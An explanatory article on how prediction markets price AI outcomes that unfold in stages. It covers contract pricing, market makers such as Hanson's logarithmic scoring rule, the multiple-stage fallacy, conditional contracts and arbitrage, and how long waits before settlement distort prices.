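# Forecasting AI Outcomes That Unfold in Stages with Prediction Markets

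## How prediction markets work and what it means for an outcome to have stages

A prediction market is an exchange on which people trade contracts on future events. The University of Iowa opened one of the first electronic markets for the 1988 US presidential election, and such markets stayed small for decades. The Congressional Research Service's *Prediction Markets* (2026) now puts annual trading, as of February 2026, at $39.7 billion on Kalshi and $36.2 billion on Polymarket, the two dominant platforms. Sports made up roughly 87% of Kalshi's total, but both platforms also list questions about AI, such as which company will have the top-ranked model on a given date or what the AI company Anthropic will be worth when it first sells shares to the public.

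AI outcomes usually unfold in stages. For example, a company announces a model and releases it, outsiders test it, and then a prediction market platform decides whether the result meets the contract's wording and pays traders accordingly. How to interpret a contract's price depends on which of these stages the contract covers and how the price was formed.

### A contract and its price

Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, use the term "winner-take-all" for a contract that pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. If the contract costs *p* dollars, with *p* between 0 and 1, a buyer who gives the event a probability *q* expects to gain *q* − *p* dollars on average.

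In August 2026, Kalshi's contract on Anthropic having the best AI model at the end of the year traded near 68 cents, according to Lance!'s *Mercado de previsão sobre quem vai dominar a IA em 2026* (2026). A trader who put the chance at 80% would expect to gain 12 cents on each "Yes" contract. A trader who put it at 55% would instead buy a "No" contract, paying 32 cents for a 45% chance of receiving a dollar. Demand for Yes pushes the price up and demand for No pushes it down until the two balance, so a price of 68 cents is customarily read as a 68% chance. *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), a rule proposed by the US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), similarly treats prices that emerge from continuous buying and selling as information about the event's probability.

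Reading a market price as a probability depends on assumptions that are easy to miss. Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, considered traders who care only about expected profit and who disagree with one another. If they have equal budgets, each bets the full amount on the side that looks profitable. Every Yes contract needs a matching No contract, so at a price of 68 cents the Yes buyers must supply 68% of the money, which means that 68% of the traders think the chance is above 68%. The same price is consistent with very different average beliefs, because it doesn't show how far above 68% the Yes buyers' estimates are or how far below it the others' are. If the Yes buyers all believe 69% and everyone else believes zero, the average is about 47%. If the Yes buyers are certain and everyone else is just below 68%, the average is about 90%.

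Wolfers and Zitzewitz argued in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (2006) that the relationship between a market's price and its traders' beliefs depends on their attitude to risk. Risk-averse traders stake more the further their belief is from the price. In one standard model (logarithmic utility), a trader with wealth *w* who believes the event has probability *q* buys *w*(*q* − *p*) / [*p*(1 − *p*)] contracts at price *p*, where a negative number means a sale. Purchases and sales then cancel only when *p* equals the wealth-weighted average belief. In a broad class of other models, they found that the price is usually close to the average belief. As a first approximation, these results justify reading the price as a probability, but the price summarizes traders' beliefs, which can be collectively wrong.

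### Order books and automated market makers

Kalshi and Polymarket each run an order book, which is a list of open offers to buy and sell. In an example from Polymarket, the best bid, the highest price anyone offers for Yes, is 34 cents, and the best ask, the lowest price at which anyone will sell, is 40 cents. The site displays the midpoint, 37%, but traders may not get that price, since buying immediately costs 40 cents and selling immediately brings in only 34. When the gap is wider than 10 cents, the site instead displays the last traded price, which may be old. A new market has no price until, say, one person offers 60 cents for Yes and another offers 40 cents for No. The platform then turns their combined dollar into one Yes contract and one No contract.

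At one point Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* displayed 66% for the range from $1.50 trillion to $1.75 trillion. Yes cost 68.3 cents and No cost 37.3, so buying both cost about $1.06 for a guaranteed payout of $1. Buying No at 37.3 cents is equivalent to selling Yes at 62.7, so a trader whose own estimate was between 62.7% and 68.3% had no reason to trade. The displayed figure was the middle of this gap, which was more than five percentage points wide. The gap is usually narrower in a market with more liquidity, meaning that people can trade larger sums without moving the price far.

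In an order book, every trade needs another trader on the other side. With an automated market maker, people can instead trade with a program that always offers to buy and sell, at a price it computes from the trades so far. Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, has used two kinds of automated market maker for its yes/no questions and switched to the second in March 2022, according to its *Guide to Market Types*. In the newer design, for a question that opens at 50%, the program holds a pool of Yes and No shares and keeps the product of their quantities constant.

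Suppose the pool starts with 100 Yes and 100 No shares, a product of 10,000. A user stakes 50 units on Yes. The program converts them into 50 Yes and 50 No shares, adds both to the pool, and gives the user Yes shares from the pool until the product is back at 10,000. The user receives about 83 Yes shares, leaving 150 No and about 67 Yes in the pool. The price of Yes, which is the No shares as a fraction of all shares in the pool, rises from 50% to 69%. If the pool had started with 1,000 of each, the same stake would have raised the price only to 52%. Greater liquidity therefore makes the probability harder to shift, as Manifold's *What is the liquidity pool?* explains.

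Somebody has to fund an automated market maker's pool, and can lose that money. The economist Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), the best-known formula for an automated market maker, caps the loss in advance. Polymarket started with an automated market maker and moved to an order book in late 2022. In a master's thesis comparing the two designs, Parshant (2025) explains that people who supplied the automated market maker's pool often withdrew before the event resolved, because one of the two outcome tokens would then become worthless. These withdrawals can make the price easier to move just as the last step of an outcome approaches.

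### Real money, play money and no money

Kalshi and Polymarket take real money. Kalshi runs an exchange under CFTC rules. Polymarket's largest exchange is offshore, and the company says it is closed to Americans. Polymarket has also bought a smaller, CFTC-approved exchange for US customers. Manifold uses a currency called mana that cannot be turned into cash, and Manifold says its traders compete for social prestige and a sense of progress. Its users write their own questions, so it covers a much wider range of topics.

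Metaculus uses forecast aggregation, in which people state probabilities directly and the site combines them into a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* stresses that the site is not a prediction market, since forecasters buy no shares and stake no money. They compete for leaderboard places, medals and tournament prizes. They can therefore forecast a question about 2040 without tying up money until it resolves, but they also can't make a trading profit from inconsistent probabilities. When a question has several mutually exclusive outcomes, Metaculus does not force the medians to add up to 100%. On an exchange, prices that added up to 110% would attract traders to sell the whole set of outcomes, unless fees and gaps between bids and asks wiped out the profit.

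Expert panels work like Metaculus, except that an organiser picks the forecasters. The organiser asks each for a probability and usually reports the median, which can differ widely from a market's price. In August 2026, Kalshi traders were bidding nearly 60 cents on Anthropic to hold first place in a coding ranking at the end of the year, while a panel of eight gave the company a median chance of 35.0%, according to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), a report from Taiwan.

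### Scoring a forecast

A single outcome cannot show which of two probability forecasts was better, because an event with a 35% chance happens fairly often. Judging forecasters requires many questions and a way to score the forecasts.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a source gave a 70% probability to each of 20 events and 14 of them happened, it was calibrated at that level. If only 9 happened, it was overconfident. The test works as well for market prices as for Metaculus medians.

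The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to an event that happens, and 30% and 60% to two events that do not. The squared gaps are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.36, and the Brier score is their average, about 0.16. Answering 50% to everything always gives a score of 0.25.

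Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast informative. If five of ten events happen, a forecaster who said 50% for each is perfectly calibrated but hasn't shown which events were more likely. Suppose a second forecaster said 80% for five of the events, four of which happened, and 20% for the other five, one of which happened. The second forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but has a Brier score of 0.16, compared with 0.25 for the first. Lower is better, and the score also rewards telling likely events from unlikely ones.

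The Brier score squares the error so that forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a simpler rule that scores forecasters by the probability they gave to the correct outcome. Under that rule, a person who believes 80% should say 100%, which raises the expected score from 0.68 to 0.80. Under the Brier score, the same exaggeration worsens the expected score from 0.16 to 0.20. Scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare, however, because anyone can get close to zero by forecasting things that are nearly certain.

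### Three meanings of "stage"

"Stage" can mean one event in a chain of different events, one of several successive deadlines for the same event, or one step in how a platform recognises that an event has happened. These meanings require different contracts, and confusing them leads people to misread prices.

In a chain of events, each one can fail separately. For example, Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, had to suspend it three days later because of US export controls, and restored it on July 1 with new safety classifiers. By late August, 商傳媒 reported, it ranked first for coding on LiveBench, a site that tests models on regularly rewritten problems. A contract on the launch would have paid in June, while one on the ranking would also have depended on the model's return and its score against every rival. Traders can bet on such events separately, or together through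 a joint contract, which pays only if all of them happen. They can also use a conditional contract, which refunds the bet if an earlier event doesn't happen.

A deadline ladder is a set of contracts on one event, each with a different deadline. Suppose that contracts on an AI company announcing a system able to do any remote office job cost 10 cents for "before 2027", 25 cents for "before 2028" and 40 cents for "before 2029". Anything that happens before 2027 also happens before 2028, so the prices should never fall as the deadlines get later. The difference between neighbouring prices gives the implied chance that the event happens between those deadlines, here 15% for 2027. If the earliest contract resolves No, the event could still happen later; an announcement in January 2027 would make that contract worthless and the next one worth a dollar. Metaculus can collect the same information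 with a single question that asks for a date, on which forecasters spread their probability over the calendar.

Recognizing an outcome takes several steps, even when it is a single event on a single date. After the event, the first step is resolution, the decision on whether it happened under the contract's rules, and the second is settlement, the payment of winning contracts. Kalshi defines the two terms this way, but its *Market FAQs* use "settled" for both steps together. Kalshi takes from one hour to more than twelve after trading closes to resolve a market, depending mostly on when the official source publishes its data, and typically pays about three hours later. Robinhood's *Event contract settlement* describes a further wait, generally up to a business day, before customers can withdraw the proceeds.

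Other markets take longer to resolve. Kalshi kept its 2024 presidential election market open until Inauguration Day, January 20, almost eleven weeks after the vote, according to Axios' *When election markets pay out (it's complicated)* (2024). On Polymarket, disputes can delay resolution. Anyone can propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750. If nobody objects within two hours, the market resolves and each winning token can be redeemed for $1. An objection opens a second round, and a second objection sends the question to a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA. A disputed resolution takes four to six days in all.

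One AI example is Polymarket's contract on which company has the best AI model at the end of 2026. It uses the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, which ranks models by people's votes between anonymous answers. Under the rules reproduced in Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?*, if the leaderboard is offline at check time, the market stays open until the leaderboard is back and resolves on the first check after that. A rival could therefore overtake the December 31 leader before the market resolves days later. Traders' money stays tied up during the delay, which can pull the price away from the probability.

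AI questions tend to combine all of these features. Outsiders cannot directly observe how capable a model is, so contract writers rely on announcements, releases and public rankings, which happen in sequence. Rankings change from month to month, so the contract needs a date. Because a private company or website keeps each ranking, recognition depends on what that source displays and when. Kalshi's coding contract has all these features. A company must finish a model, release it, keep it available and get it scored, and that score must be the highest on LiveBench at 10 a.m. Eastern time on December 31, 2026. Kalshi ignores later revisions. If a company without a contract of its own comes first, all nine listed contracts pay nothing. A trader could be right about which of the listed companies builds the best coding model and still lose because the model came out on January 2, or because LiveBench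 corrected its table at 11 a.m. on December 31, an hour after the deadline.

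## Theory: how a market can price a chain of events

Kalshi's coding contract puts one price on a whole series of steps, from finishing a model to topping the LiveBench table on December 31. The chain rule of probability connects such a price to the chances of the separate steps. For three events,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B),

where P(B|A) means the probability of B if A happens. The rule holds whether or not the events are related, and longer chains work the same way.

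Suppose an AI company is working on an open problem in mathematics that carries a cash prize. A is the company announcing a proof this year, B is mathematicians verifying that proof, and C is the prize committee paying out. Suppose also that the chance of an announcement is 0.5, the chance that an announced proof passes verification is 0.8, and the chance that the committee pays for a verified proof is 0.4 (its rules might exclude AI). The chance that all three happen is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.16.

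If every one of those estimates is five points too high, the true figure is 0.45 × 0.75 × 0.35, or about 0.12. If every one is five points too low, it is about 0.21, nearly 1.8 times as high. Yet few people could say with confidence whether a stage has a 75% or an 80% chance. For small errors, the percentage error in the product is roughly the sum of the percentage errors at the stages, so a five-point error matters most at the stage with the lowest probability. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, but a forecaster who is consistently too high or too low doesn't benefit from this. Over ten stages, lowering the probability of each from 90% to 85% reduces the overall probability from about 35% to 20%.

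### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination, which Trump went on to win. HotAir's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015) excerpts the article, in which Silver explained that he gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages, from an early "free-for-all" through the Iowa and New Hampshire votes to a possible fight at the party convention. Multiplying the six probabilities gives 1.6%, or about 2%.

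The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used the case to illustrate what is now known as the "multiple-stage fallacy". *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on the wiki of the forum LessWrong, describes the mistake as listing many stages, giving each a probability, multiplying the probabilities, and trusting the small result. This method can make almost any event look unlikely, including events that have happened.

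By late March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages, and prediction markets put his chance of winning the nomination at 75%. Silver's figures implied 25% for a candidate in that position. The comparison is a little unfair, because the 25% had to cover candidates who got through four stages only narrowly, while traders in March knew how well Trump had done. But the gap is wide, and Silver came to think the original estimate was too low. *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016), a MetaFilter thread, quotes him as saying in May that 10% or 15% would have been appropriate. An average chance of only 68% to 73% per stage, instead of 50%, would give those figures.

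Several mistakes can make the product too small. One is to treat the stages as independent and multiply their overall probabilities. In the proof example, the overall chance is 0.40 for verification and 0.16 for the prize. Multiplying 0.5 × 0.40 × 0.16 gives about 0.03, a fifth of the correct 0.16, because it counts the risk of no announcement three times.

Forecasters who know that they need conditional probabilities can still set them too low. Imagining that a candidate has won four stages changes people's minds less than watching it happen. Someone who doubts that AI can prove the theorem may be just as doubtful that an announced proof will pass verification, although a company would probably check a proof carefully before announcing it.

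A list of stages can also leave out other routes to the same result. Trump won enough delegates to avoid a convention fight, so the sixth stage never took place. In the proof example, the chance that mathematicians reject the first version is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, and the company might then repair it. If half of such repairs succeed and the committee pays for 40% of those, the extra route raises the chance of a prize from 16% to 18%. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns of the opposite error, in which listing many alternative routes makes an event look too likely.

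People are also reluctant to give extreme probabilities. The wiki article suggests that the 75% price in March 2016 might have combined an 80% chance of winning enough delegates with a 90% chance of then surviving the convention. Without a market price to support it, 90% would have sounded overconfident. A forecaster who never gives any stage more than 80% will put a ten-stage event at 11% or less, and whoever lists the stages chooses how many there are.

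Yudkowsky concluded that people should avoid the method altogether. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman disagreed. Yudkowsky had criticized Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing people at death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman replied that each probability in the estimate assumed the earlier steps had succeeded, and that there was only one main route to revival. Kaufman conceded that it is hard to imagine the earlier successes vividly enough, and that a first version of the estimate had given unspecified "other" failures a 75% chance.

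Kaufman argues for breaking a forecast into stages because people have little basis for guessing directly about something large and uncertain. Working through the steps also guards against the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long projects will take. Businesses routinely forecast sales by multiplying together the shares of visitors who complete each step towards a purchase, and Kaufman thinks these forecasts do fairly well. But businesses can count the visitors at each step, and nobody has such counts for a one-off AI proof.

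Kaufman points out that two disputed examples can't show whether the method helps on average. But a forecaster can also estimate the final event directly, and treat a large gap between the two estimates as a sign that one is wrong. In a prediction market with contracts on the stages and on the final event, traders can make money by finding such gaps.

### Building a conditional contract

A joint contract on the first two stages pays $1 if the company announces a proof and mathematicians verify it. A conditional contract on verification, given an announcement, also pays $1 if both happen, but it refunds the purchase price if the company never announces a proof. It pays nothing if the proof fails verification. *Probability and Asset Updating using Bayesian Networks for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Sun, Hanson and colleagues, 2012) describes how a trader can get the same result as the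 conditional contract by combining the joint contract with a No contract on the announcement. At the probabilities above, these cost 40 and 50 cents per $1 of payout.

| Purchase | Announced and verified | Announced, not verified | Not announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 joint contract, for 40 cents | $1 | $0 | $0 |
| 0.8 No contracts on the announcement, for 40 cents | $0 | $0 | $0.80 |
| Both together, for 80 cents | $1 | $0 | $0.80 |

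The number of No contracts must equal the conditional price, *x*, for the refund to equal the price paid. So *x* = P(A and B) + *x* × (1 − P(A)), which rearranges to *x* = P(A and B) / P(A). Here *x* is 0.40 / 0.50, or 80 cents.

Conditional prices are unreliable when liquidity is low because they are calculated by dividing one price by another. Suppose traders can buy the joint contract at 43 cents and sell it at 37, and can buy No on the announcement at 53 and sell it at 47. Each quote is within three cents of the fair price, yet building the conditional contract costs about 91 cents and selling it brings in only about 70. The problem is worse when the condition is unlikely. If the joint contract costs 4 cents and the announcement contract 5, a one-cent fall in the joint price cuts the conditional probability from 80% to 60%. Even an accurate conditional price doesn't show that one event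 causes the other, because it measures only how often they go together.

### Keeping a chain and a deadline ladder consistent

When related prices are inconsistent, a trader can make a profit whatever happens, which is called arbitrage. Suppose the conditional contract falls to 70 cents while the joint contract stays at 40 and the announcement contract at 50. A trader buys the conditional contract, sells a joint contract, and buys 0.7 of an announcement contract for 35 cents. The package costs 65 cents net and is worth 70 cents in all three columns of the table. These trades push the prices back towards the chain rule.

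A joint contract should also never cost more than a contract on one of its parts. If the joint contract costs 45 cents and verification alone costs 40, a trader can buy No on the joint contract for 55 and Yes on verification for 40. The pair costs 95 cents and pays at least a dollar. Real prices can break this rule. On Kalshi, a trader who wants a particular combination asks dealers for a quote, and the dealers don't have to use a common set of probabilities. *ParlayMarket* (Rana, Nadkarni and colleagues, 2026) found quotes for combinations above the price of one of the parts.

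If a contract's wording makes each stage impossible without the one before, the contract on the last stage is a joint contract on all of them. The announcement, verification and prize contracts would then cost 50, 40 and 16 cents, and dividing each price by the one before it would give the conditional probabilities of 80% and 40%. The wording matters because a contract that pays if the committee awards the prize to anyone would also cover a rival's proof.

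The same reasoning applies to deadline ladders. Suppose a Yes contract on an event happening "before 2027" costs 28 cents, while one for "before 2028" costs 25. A trader can buy Yes on the later deadline for 25 cents and No on the earlier one for 72, a total of 97. The Yes contract pays a dollar if the event happens before 2027, the No contract pays a dollar if it happens after 2027 or never, and both pay if it happens during 2027. The trader gains at least three cents, less any fees, provided both contracts define the event the same way.

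Arbitrage keeps a ladder's prices from falling as the deadlines get later, but it doesn't determine how fast they rise. In the earlier ladder of 10, 25 and 40 cents, the event has the same 15% chance of happening in 2027 as in 2028. But the chance that it happens in a given year if it hasn't happened already rises from 15/90, or about 17%, in 2027 to 15/75, or 20%, in 2028. Forecasters who think progress is speeding up should compare these conditional probabilities, since they can rise even when the price steps are equal.

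Consistent prices can still be wrong. Announcement, verification and prize contracts could trade at 30, 27 and 5 cents or at 50, 40 and 16 cents. Both sets of prices satisfy every rule in this section, but at most one can match the true probabilities.

### The logarithmic market scoring rule

Arbitrage needs people to trade with, and offering many combinations leaves few traders for each one. Nechepurenko (2026), in *On-Demand Combinatorial Event Markets on Kalshi*, counted 7.6 million combination contracts that appeared on Kalshi in one week of August 2026, built from 83,701 underlying contracts. About 35% of the combinations had any trading volume. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, proposed addressing this shortage of traders with an automated market maker that would quote a price for every combination.

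Hanson's design is based on the logarithmic scoring rule, under which a forecaster receives a constant plus *b* ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that happened, ln is the natural logarithm and *b* is a fixed sum of money. In *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, Hanson (2007) turned this rule into a market by letting anyone replace the current forecast. That person receives the score for the new forecast and pays the score for the old one. Someone who moves the probability of the actual outcome from *p* to *p*′ therefore ends up with *b* ln(*p*′/*p*), which is a gain if the probability went up and a loss if it went down.

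Traders can get the same deal by buying contracts. Let *q*ᵢ be the number of contracts that the program has sold on outcome *i*, and let

C(*q*) = *b* ln Σ exp(*q*ᵢ/*b*),

where the sum runs over all *n* possible outcomes. A trader whose purchase changes the quantities from *q* to *q*′ pays C(*q*′) − C(*q*). The price of a very small purchase is the rate at which C rises with *q*ᵢ, which is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*q*ᵢ/*b*) / Σ exp(*q*ⱼ/*b*).

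These prices always add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives *q*ᵢ = C(*q*) + *b* ln *p*ᵢ. So if outcome *i* happens, a trader's profit (the contracts gained on *i* minus the payment) is exactly *b* ln(*p*′ᵢ/*p*ᵢ), as under the scoring rule.

The program's largest possible loss follows from the same equation. Before any sales, C equals *b* ln *n* and every outcome has a price of 1/*n*. If outcome *i* happens, the program pays out *q*ᵢ dollars after taking in C(*q*) − *b* ln *n*. Its loss is the difference, which equals *b* ln *n* + *b* ln *p*ᵢ. Since *p*ᵢ is at most 1, its logarithm is at most zero, so the loss is at most *b* ln *n*.

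In a yes/no market on the announcement with *b* at $100 and an opening price of 50%, a trader who believes the chance is 80% can bring the price to 80% by buying about 139 Yes contracts for $91.63. The trader makes $47.00 if the announcement happens and loses $91.63 if it doesn't, an expected gain of $19.27. Pushing the price to 90% would add $11.78 to the possible gain and $69.31 to the possible loss, lowering the expected gain by $4.44. A trader who cares only about the expected profit on this trade therefore does best by stopping at 80%.

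The sponsor of this market can lose at most $100 × ln 2, or $69.31. A larger *b* adds liquidity but raises the maximum loss proportionally.

### Betting on one link of the chain

The program prices a chain by treating every combination of results as a separate outcome. Three yes/no events have eight combinations, and the price of any event is the sum of the prices of the combinations in which it happens. A specialist in checking proofs can then change P(B|A), the chance of verification given an announcement, without predicting whether the company will announce anything.

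Suppose the specialist raises P(B|A) from 0.8 to 0.9, with *b* at $100. If the company announces a proof and mathematicians verify it, the specialist gains $100 × ln(0.9/0.8), or $11.78. If the proof fails, the specialist loses $69.31, which is $100 × ln(0.1/0.2). If there is no announcement, the specialist neither gains nor loses. *Trade-based Asset Model using Dynamic Junction Tree for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Sun, Laskey and colleagues, 2014) derives the payoff from the chain rule. The probability of each combination is a product, and the trade changes only one factor in it, so the other factors cancel when the new probability is divided by the old.

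After the trade, P(A) is still 0.5, but the joint probability of announcement and verification has risen from 0.40 to 0.45. If the chance that the committee pays for a verified proof stays at 0.4, the chance of the whole chain rises from 16% to 18%. Hanson proved that a bet on B given A never changes P(A) under the logarithmic rule, and that no other market scoring rule can guarantee this when there are three or more outcomes. This property lets specialists bet on different stages without changing each other's estimates.

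However, the reward for correcting a late stage is smaller. If 0.9 is the right figure, the specialist expects to make $3.67 if there is an announcement, but only about $1.84 before knowing whether there will be one. The same correction to a stage with a 5% chance of being reached would be worth 18 cents. Forecasters therefore have the least to gain from careful work on the stages least likely to be reached.

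### Many outcomes at little extra cost

Each added yes/no stage doubles the number of combinations, so *k* stages have 2^*k*. The sponsor's worst-case loss is *b* ln(2^*k*), which equals *k* × *b* ln 2, so it grows only in proportion to *k*. If *b* is $100, three stages have 8 combinations and a maximum loss of $208, while ten stages have 1,024 combinations and a maximum loss of $693. Ten separate yes/no markets with the same *b* would have the same maximum loss. Hanson showed more generally that a sponsor who has funded logarithmic markets on the base events pays nothing extra to cover all their combinations.

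A strict chain is cheaper still, because most of the combinations are impossible. With announcement, verification and prize, there are only four possible results:

- no announcement (50%)
- an announcement that fails verification (10%)
- a verified proof without a prize (24%)
- a prize (16%)

A program that lists only these four has a maximum loss of $100 × ln 4, or $139. A chain of ten stages and a deadline ladder with ten dates each have only eleven possible results. A sponsor can also open the market at its own best estimates instead of equal prices. In the proof example, this lowers the most it should expect to lose to about $121 but raises the worst case to $230, if the 10% outcome happens.

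### Why exact prices are hard to compute

A computer can price a single strict chain instantly. Pricing gets harder when a market covers many events that can combine freely, such as releases, rankings and export rules for several companies, because the LMSR formula adds up a term for every combination. Thirty yes/no events have over a billion combinations. Sun and colleagues put the practical limit for this direct method at about 20 related events.

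No shortcut for computing prices works in general. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (Chen, Fortnow and colleagues, 2008) proved that computing LMSR prices is #P-hard even if people may bet only on pairs of events. A #P-hard task is at least as hard as every problem in #P, a class of counting problems such as counting all the solutions to a puzzle. These are believed to be even harder than finding one solution.

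The proof uses a market's prices to count the solutions to a logic puzzle. Suppose the puzzle has *m* statements of the form "X or Y" about *N* events, and a trader buys *b* ln(2^*N*) contracts on each statement. In the LMSR sum, every combination of events that satisfies all the statements then has a weight of 2^(*mN*). Every other combination has a weight of at most 2^((*m*−1)*N*), so all the failures together weigh less than a single solution. Dividing the sum by 2^(*mN*) and rounding down gives the number of solutions. Since the sum can be calculated from the market's prices, a fast way to compute prices would also be a fast way to count solutions, and this counting problem is known to be #P-hard. The result also applies to joint contracts, because buying "X and Y" amounts to selling "not X or not Y". *Efficiency of Constant Log Utility Market Makers* (2025) extends the hardness result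 to a wider class of automated market makers, so replacing the LMSR with a similar formula may not make prices easier to compute.

### Bayesian networks

The hardness result concerns the worst case, and real events often have a simpler structure. A Bayesian network represents that structure as a diagram with arrows from each event to the events that depend directly on it. In a chain of ten events where each depends only on the one before, the program needs 19 probabilities instead of 1,023. It needs one for the first event and two for each of the other nine, one if the previous event happened and one if it didn't.

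A bet that ties together two events with no direct link in the diagram may create a dependence that the network can't represent. In *Price Updating in Combinatorial Prediction Markets with Bayesian Networks*, Pennock and Xia (2011) worked out which bets preserve the network's structure, for networks in which any two direct causes of the same event are themselves linked. A market can accept those bets and keep its prices exact, and it can either refuse other bets or approximate their effect on prices.

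Sun and colleagues built a working version that groups closely related events into overlapping clusters and passes updates between them. In their small test market, events E and F both depend on D. When a trader raised the chance of D, given one outcome of F, from 0.52 to 0.70, the overall chance of D rose from 0.58 to 0.72. The chance of E rose from 0.80 to 0.85, although the trade did not involve E, and the chance of F stayed the same.

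The time this takes depends mainly on the size of the largest cluster, measured by treewidth, and much less on the total number of events. Sun and colleagues tested random networks of 30 to 960 events. Their program handled a treewidth of 10 easily but slowed noticeably at 20. It would easily handle a set of staged AI forecasts with a few links between companies, but it might not if a single event, such as a new export rule, interacted with everything else in complicated ways.

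The same program also releases money that a trader doesn't need to set aside. Suppose someone buys a conditional contract at 80 cents under each of four conditions, only one of which can come true. Held separately, the contracts tie up $3.20. But at least three of them will be refunded, so the trader can lose at most 80 cents. By tracking each trader's holdings across the whole network, the program can free the remaining $2.40 for other bets.

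### Automated market makers for parlays

Recent designs come from sports betting, where joint contracts are called parlays. The simplest approach is to multiply the prices of the separate events, or legs. In the proof example, that gives 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 cents, for a joint contract on announcement and verification that is worth 40. Rana and colleagues point out that trading never corrects this price, because sales of the joint contract don't change the prices of the legs. Informed traders can therefore keep buying at 20 cents.

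ParlayMarket keeps one number for each event and one for how strongly each pair of events is correlated, so ten events need 55 numbers. The program derives every price from this shared model and adjusts the numbers after each trade, so a bet on one parlay also corrects the prices of related ones. The program's expected loss grows at most with the square of the number of events. No design can avoid this in the worst case, since each pair may have a hidden correlation that the program has to pay traders to reveal. The model works well for a chain in which each stage depends only on the one before, but it would misprice a prize that depends on some special combination of three events, because it has no number for triples.

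*APMM* (Moshrefi, Rana and Viswanath, 2026) instead keeps a separate LMSR market for every set of legs, but builds the price of each larger set on the trades in the smaller ones. The name stands for "automated parlay market maker", and a revised version of the paper changes it to LOPMM. After traders have set the prices of A and B, the market for the pair starts at the product of those prices, and the program pays only for information about how the two are related. The time needed to quote a price depends on the number of legs in the parlay, not on the number of events the market covers.

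Moshrefi and colleagues tested the design on records of Kalshi bets on 83 basketball games. Unconnected LMSR markets would have lost $174,050 on the parlays, while APMM would have come within $31 of breaking even. The saving would be far smaller for tightly linked stages. Applying their loss formulas to the first two stages of the proof example, with *b* at $100 and even starting odds, gives an expected loss of $46 for unconnected markets and $44 for APMM. Most of that loss pays traders for the information that verification can't happen without an announcement, which a contract writer could have built in from the start.

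APMM's guarantees also assume that traders are informed and honest. Moshrefi and colleagues warn that a strategic trader might find a loop of individually valid bets that takes money from the program each time it is repeated. A single LMSR over all the combinations prevents this because the total that traders pay depends only on the starting and final quantities, but its prices are very hard to compute.

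## Theory: what waiting for the last stage does to prices

The calculations so far treat a dollar paid later as equal to a dollar today. This approximation is close enough for a contract that settles next week. But in the proof example, mathematicians could take months to verify the proof and the committee could take years to award the prize. A contract on the prize would tie up traders' money all that time.

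### Opportunity cost

*Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) describes a trader who can buy a contract for 50 cents and thinks the event has a 60% chance of happening. The trader expects to gain 10 cents, a return of 20%. That is an excellent deal if the contract pays tomorrow. If it pays in five years, the expected gain is still 10 cents, but a bond yielding 4% a year would turn the same 50 cents into almost 61 cents with far less risk, and the stock market might turn it into 75 cents.

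The return that the trader gives up is called the opportunity cost. It grows the longer the money is locked up, while the gain from correcting a wrong price stays the same, so small errors in long-term prices aren't worth correcting. If bonds pay 4% a year, a 50-cent contract is worth buying only if the trader puts the chance above 52% when it settles in one year, or above 61% when it settles in five.

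Traders can sell before the market resolves, but the next buyer will pay less because of the remaining wait. Selling early is profitable only if other traders have come to share the seller's view by then and the market is liquid enough to absorb the sale.

### Why waiting pulls prices towards 50%

The opportunity cost is higher on the more expensive side of a bet, as Antweiler showed in *Long-Term Prediction Markets* (2012). When Yes trades at 20 cents, a Yes buyer ties up 20 cents and a No buyer 80.

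Suppose an event has a 20% chance, the contract settles in a year, and traders can earn 4% elsewhere. If the price slips to 18 cents, Yes buyers expect to make 2 cents on 18, or 11.1%, and they push it back up. If the price rises to 22 cents, No buyers pay 78 cents for a contract worth 80 cents on average, a return of 2.6%. That is less than the 4% they can earn elsewhere, so they don't trade and the error persists. Traders expect to earn more than 4% only if they buy Yes below 19.2 cents or No when the Yes price is above 23.1 cents. With five years to wait, the price could stay anywhere between about 16 and 34 cents.

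Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, worked out which traders drop out. In their model, a dollar at settlement is worth 1/*b* dollars today, where *b* is greater than 1 and grows with the wait. A risk-neutral trader who gives the event a probability *q* buys Yes at price *p* only if *q* > *pb*, and buys No only if 1 − *q* > (1 − *p*)*b*. Traders stay out of the market if

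1 − (1 − *p*)*b* < *q* < *pb*.

When the price is 80 cents and *b* is 1.1, this no-trade region runs from 78% to 88%, so it extends two points below the price and eight points above it. If traders' estimates cluster around a single value, more potential Yes buyers than No buyers drop out, and the price falls until the two sides balance. At 20 cents the region runs from 12% to 22%, so more No buyers drop out and the price rises.

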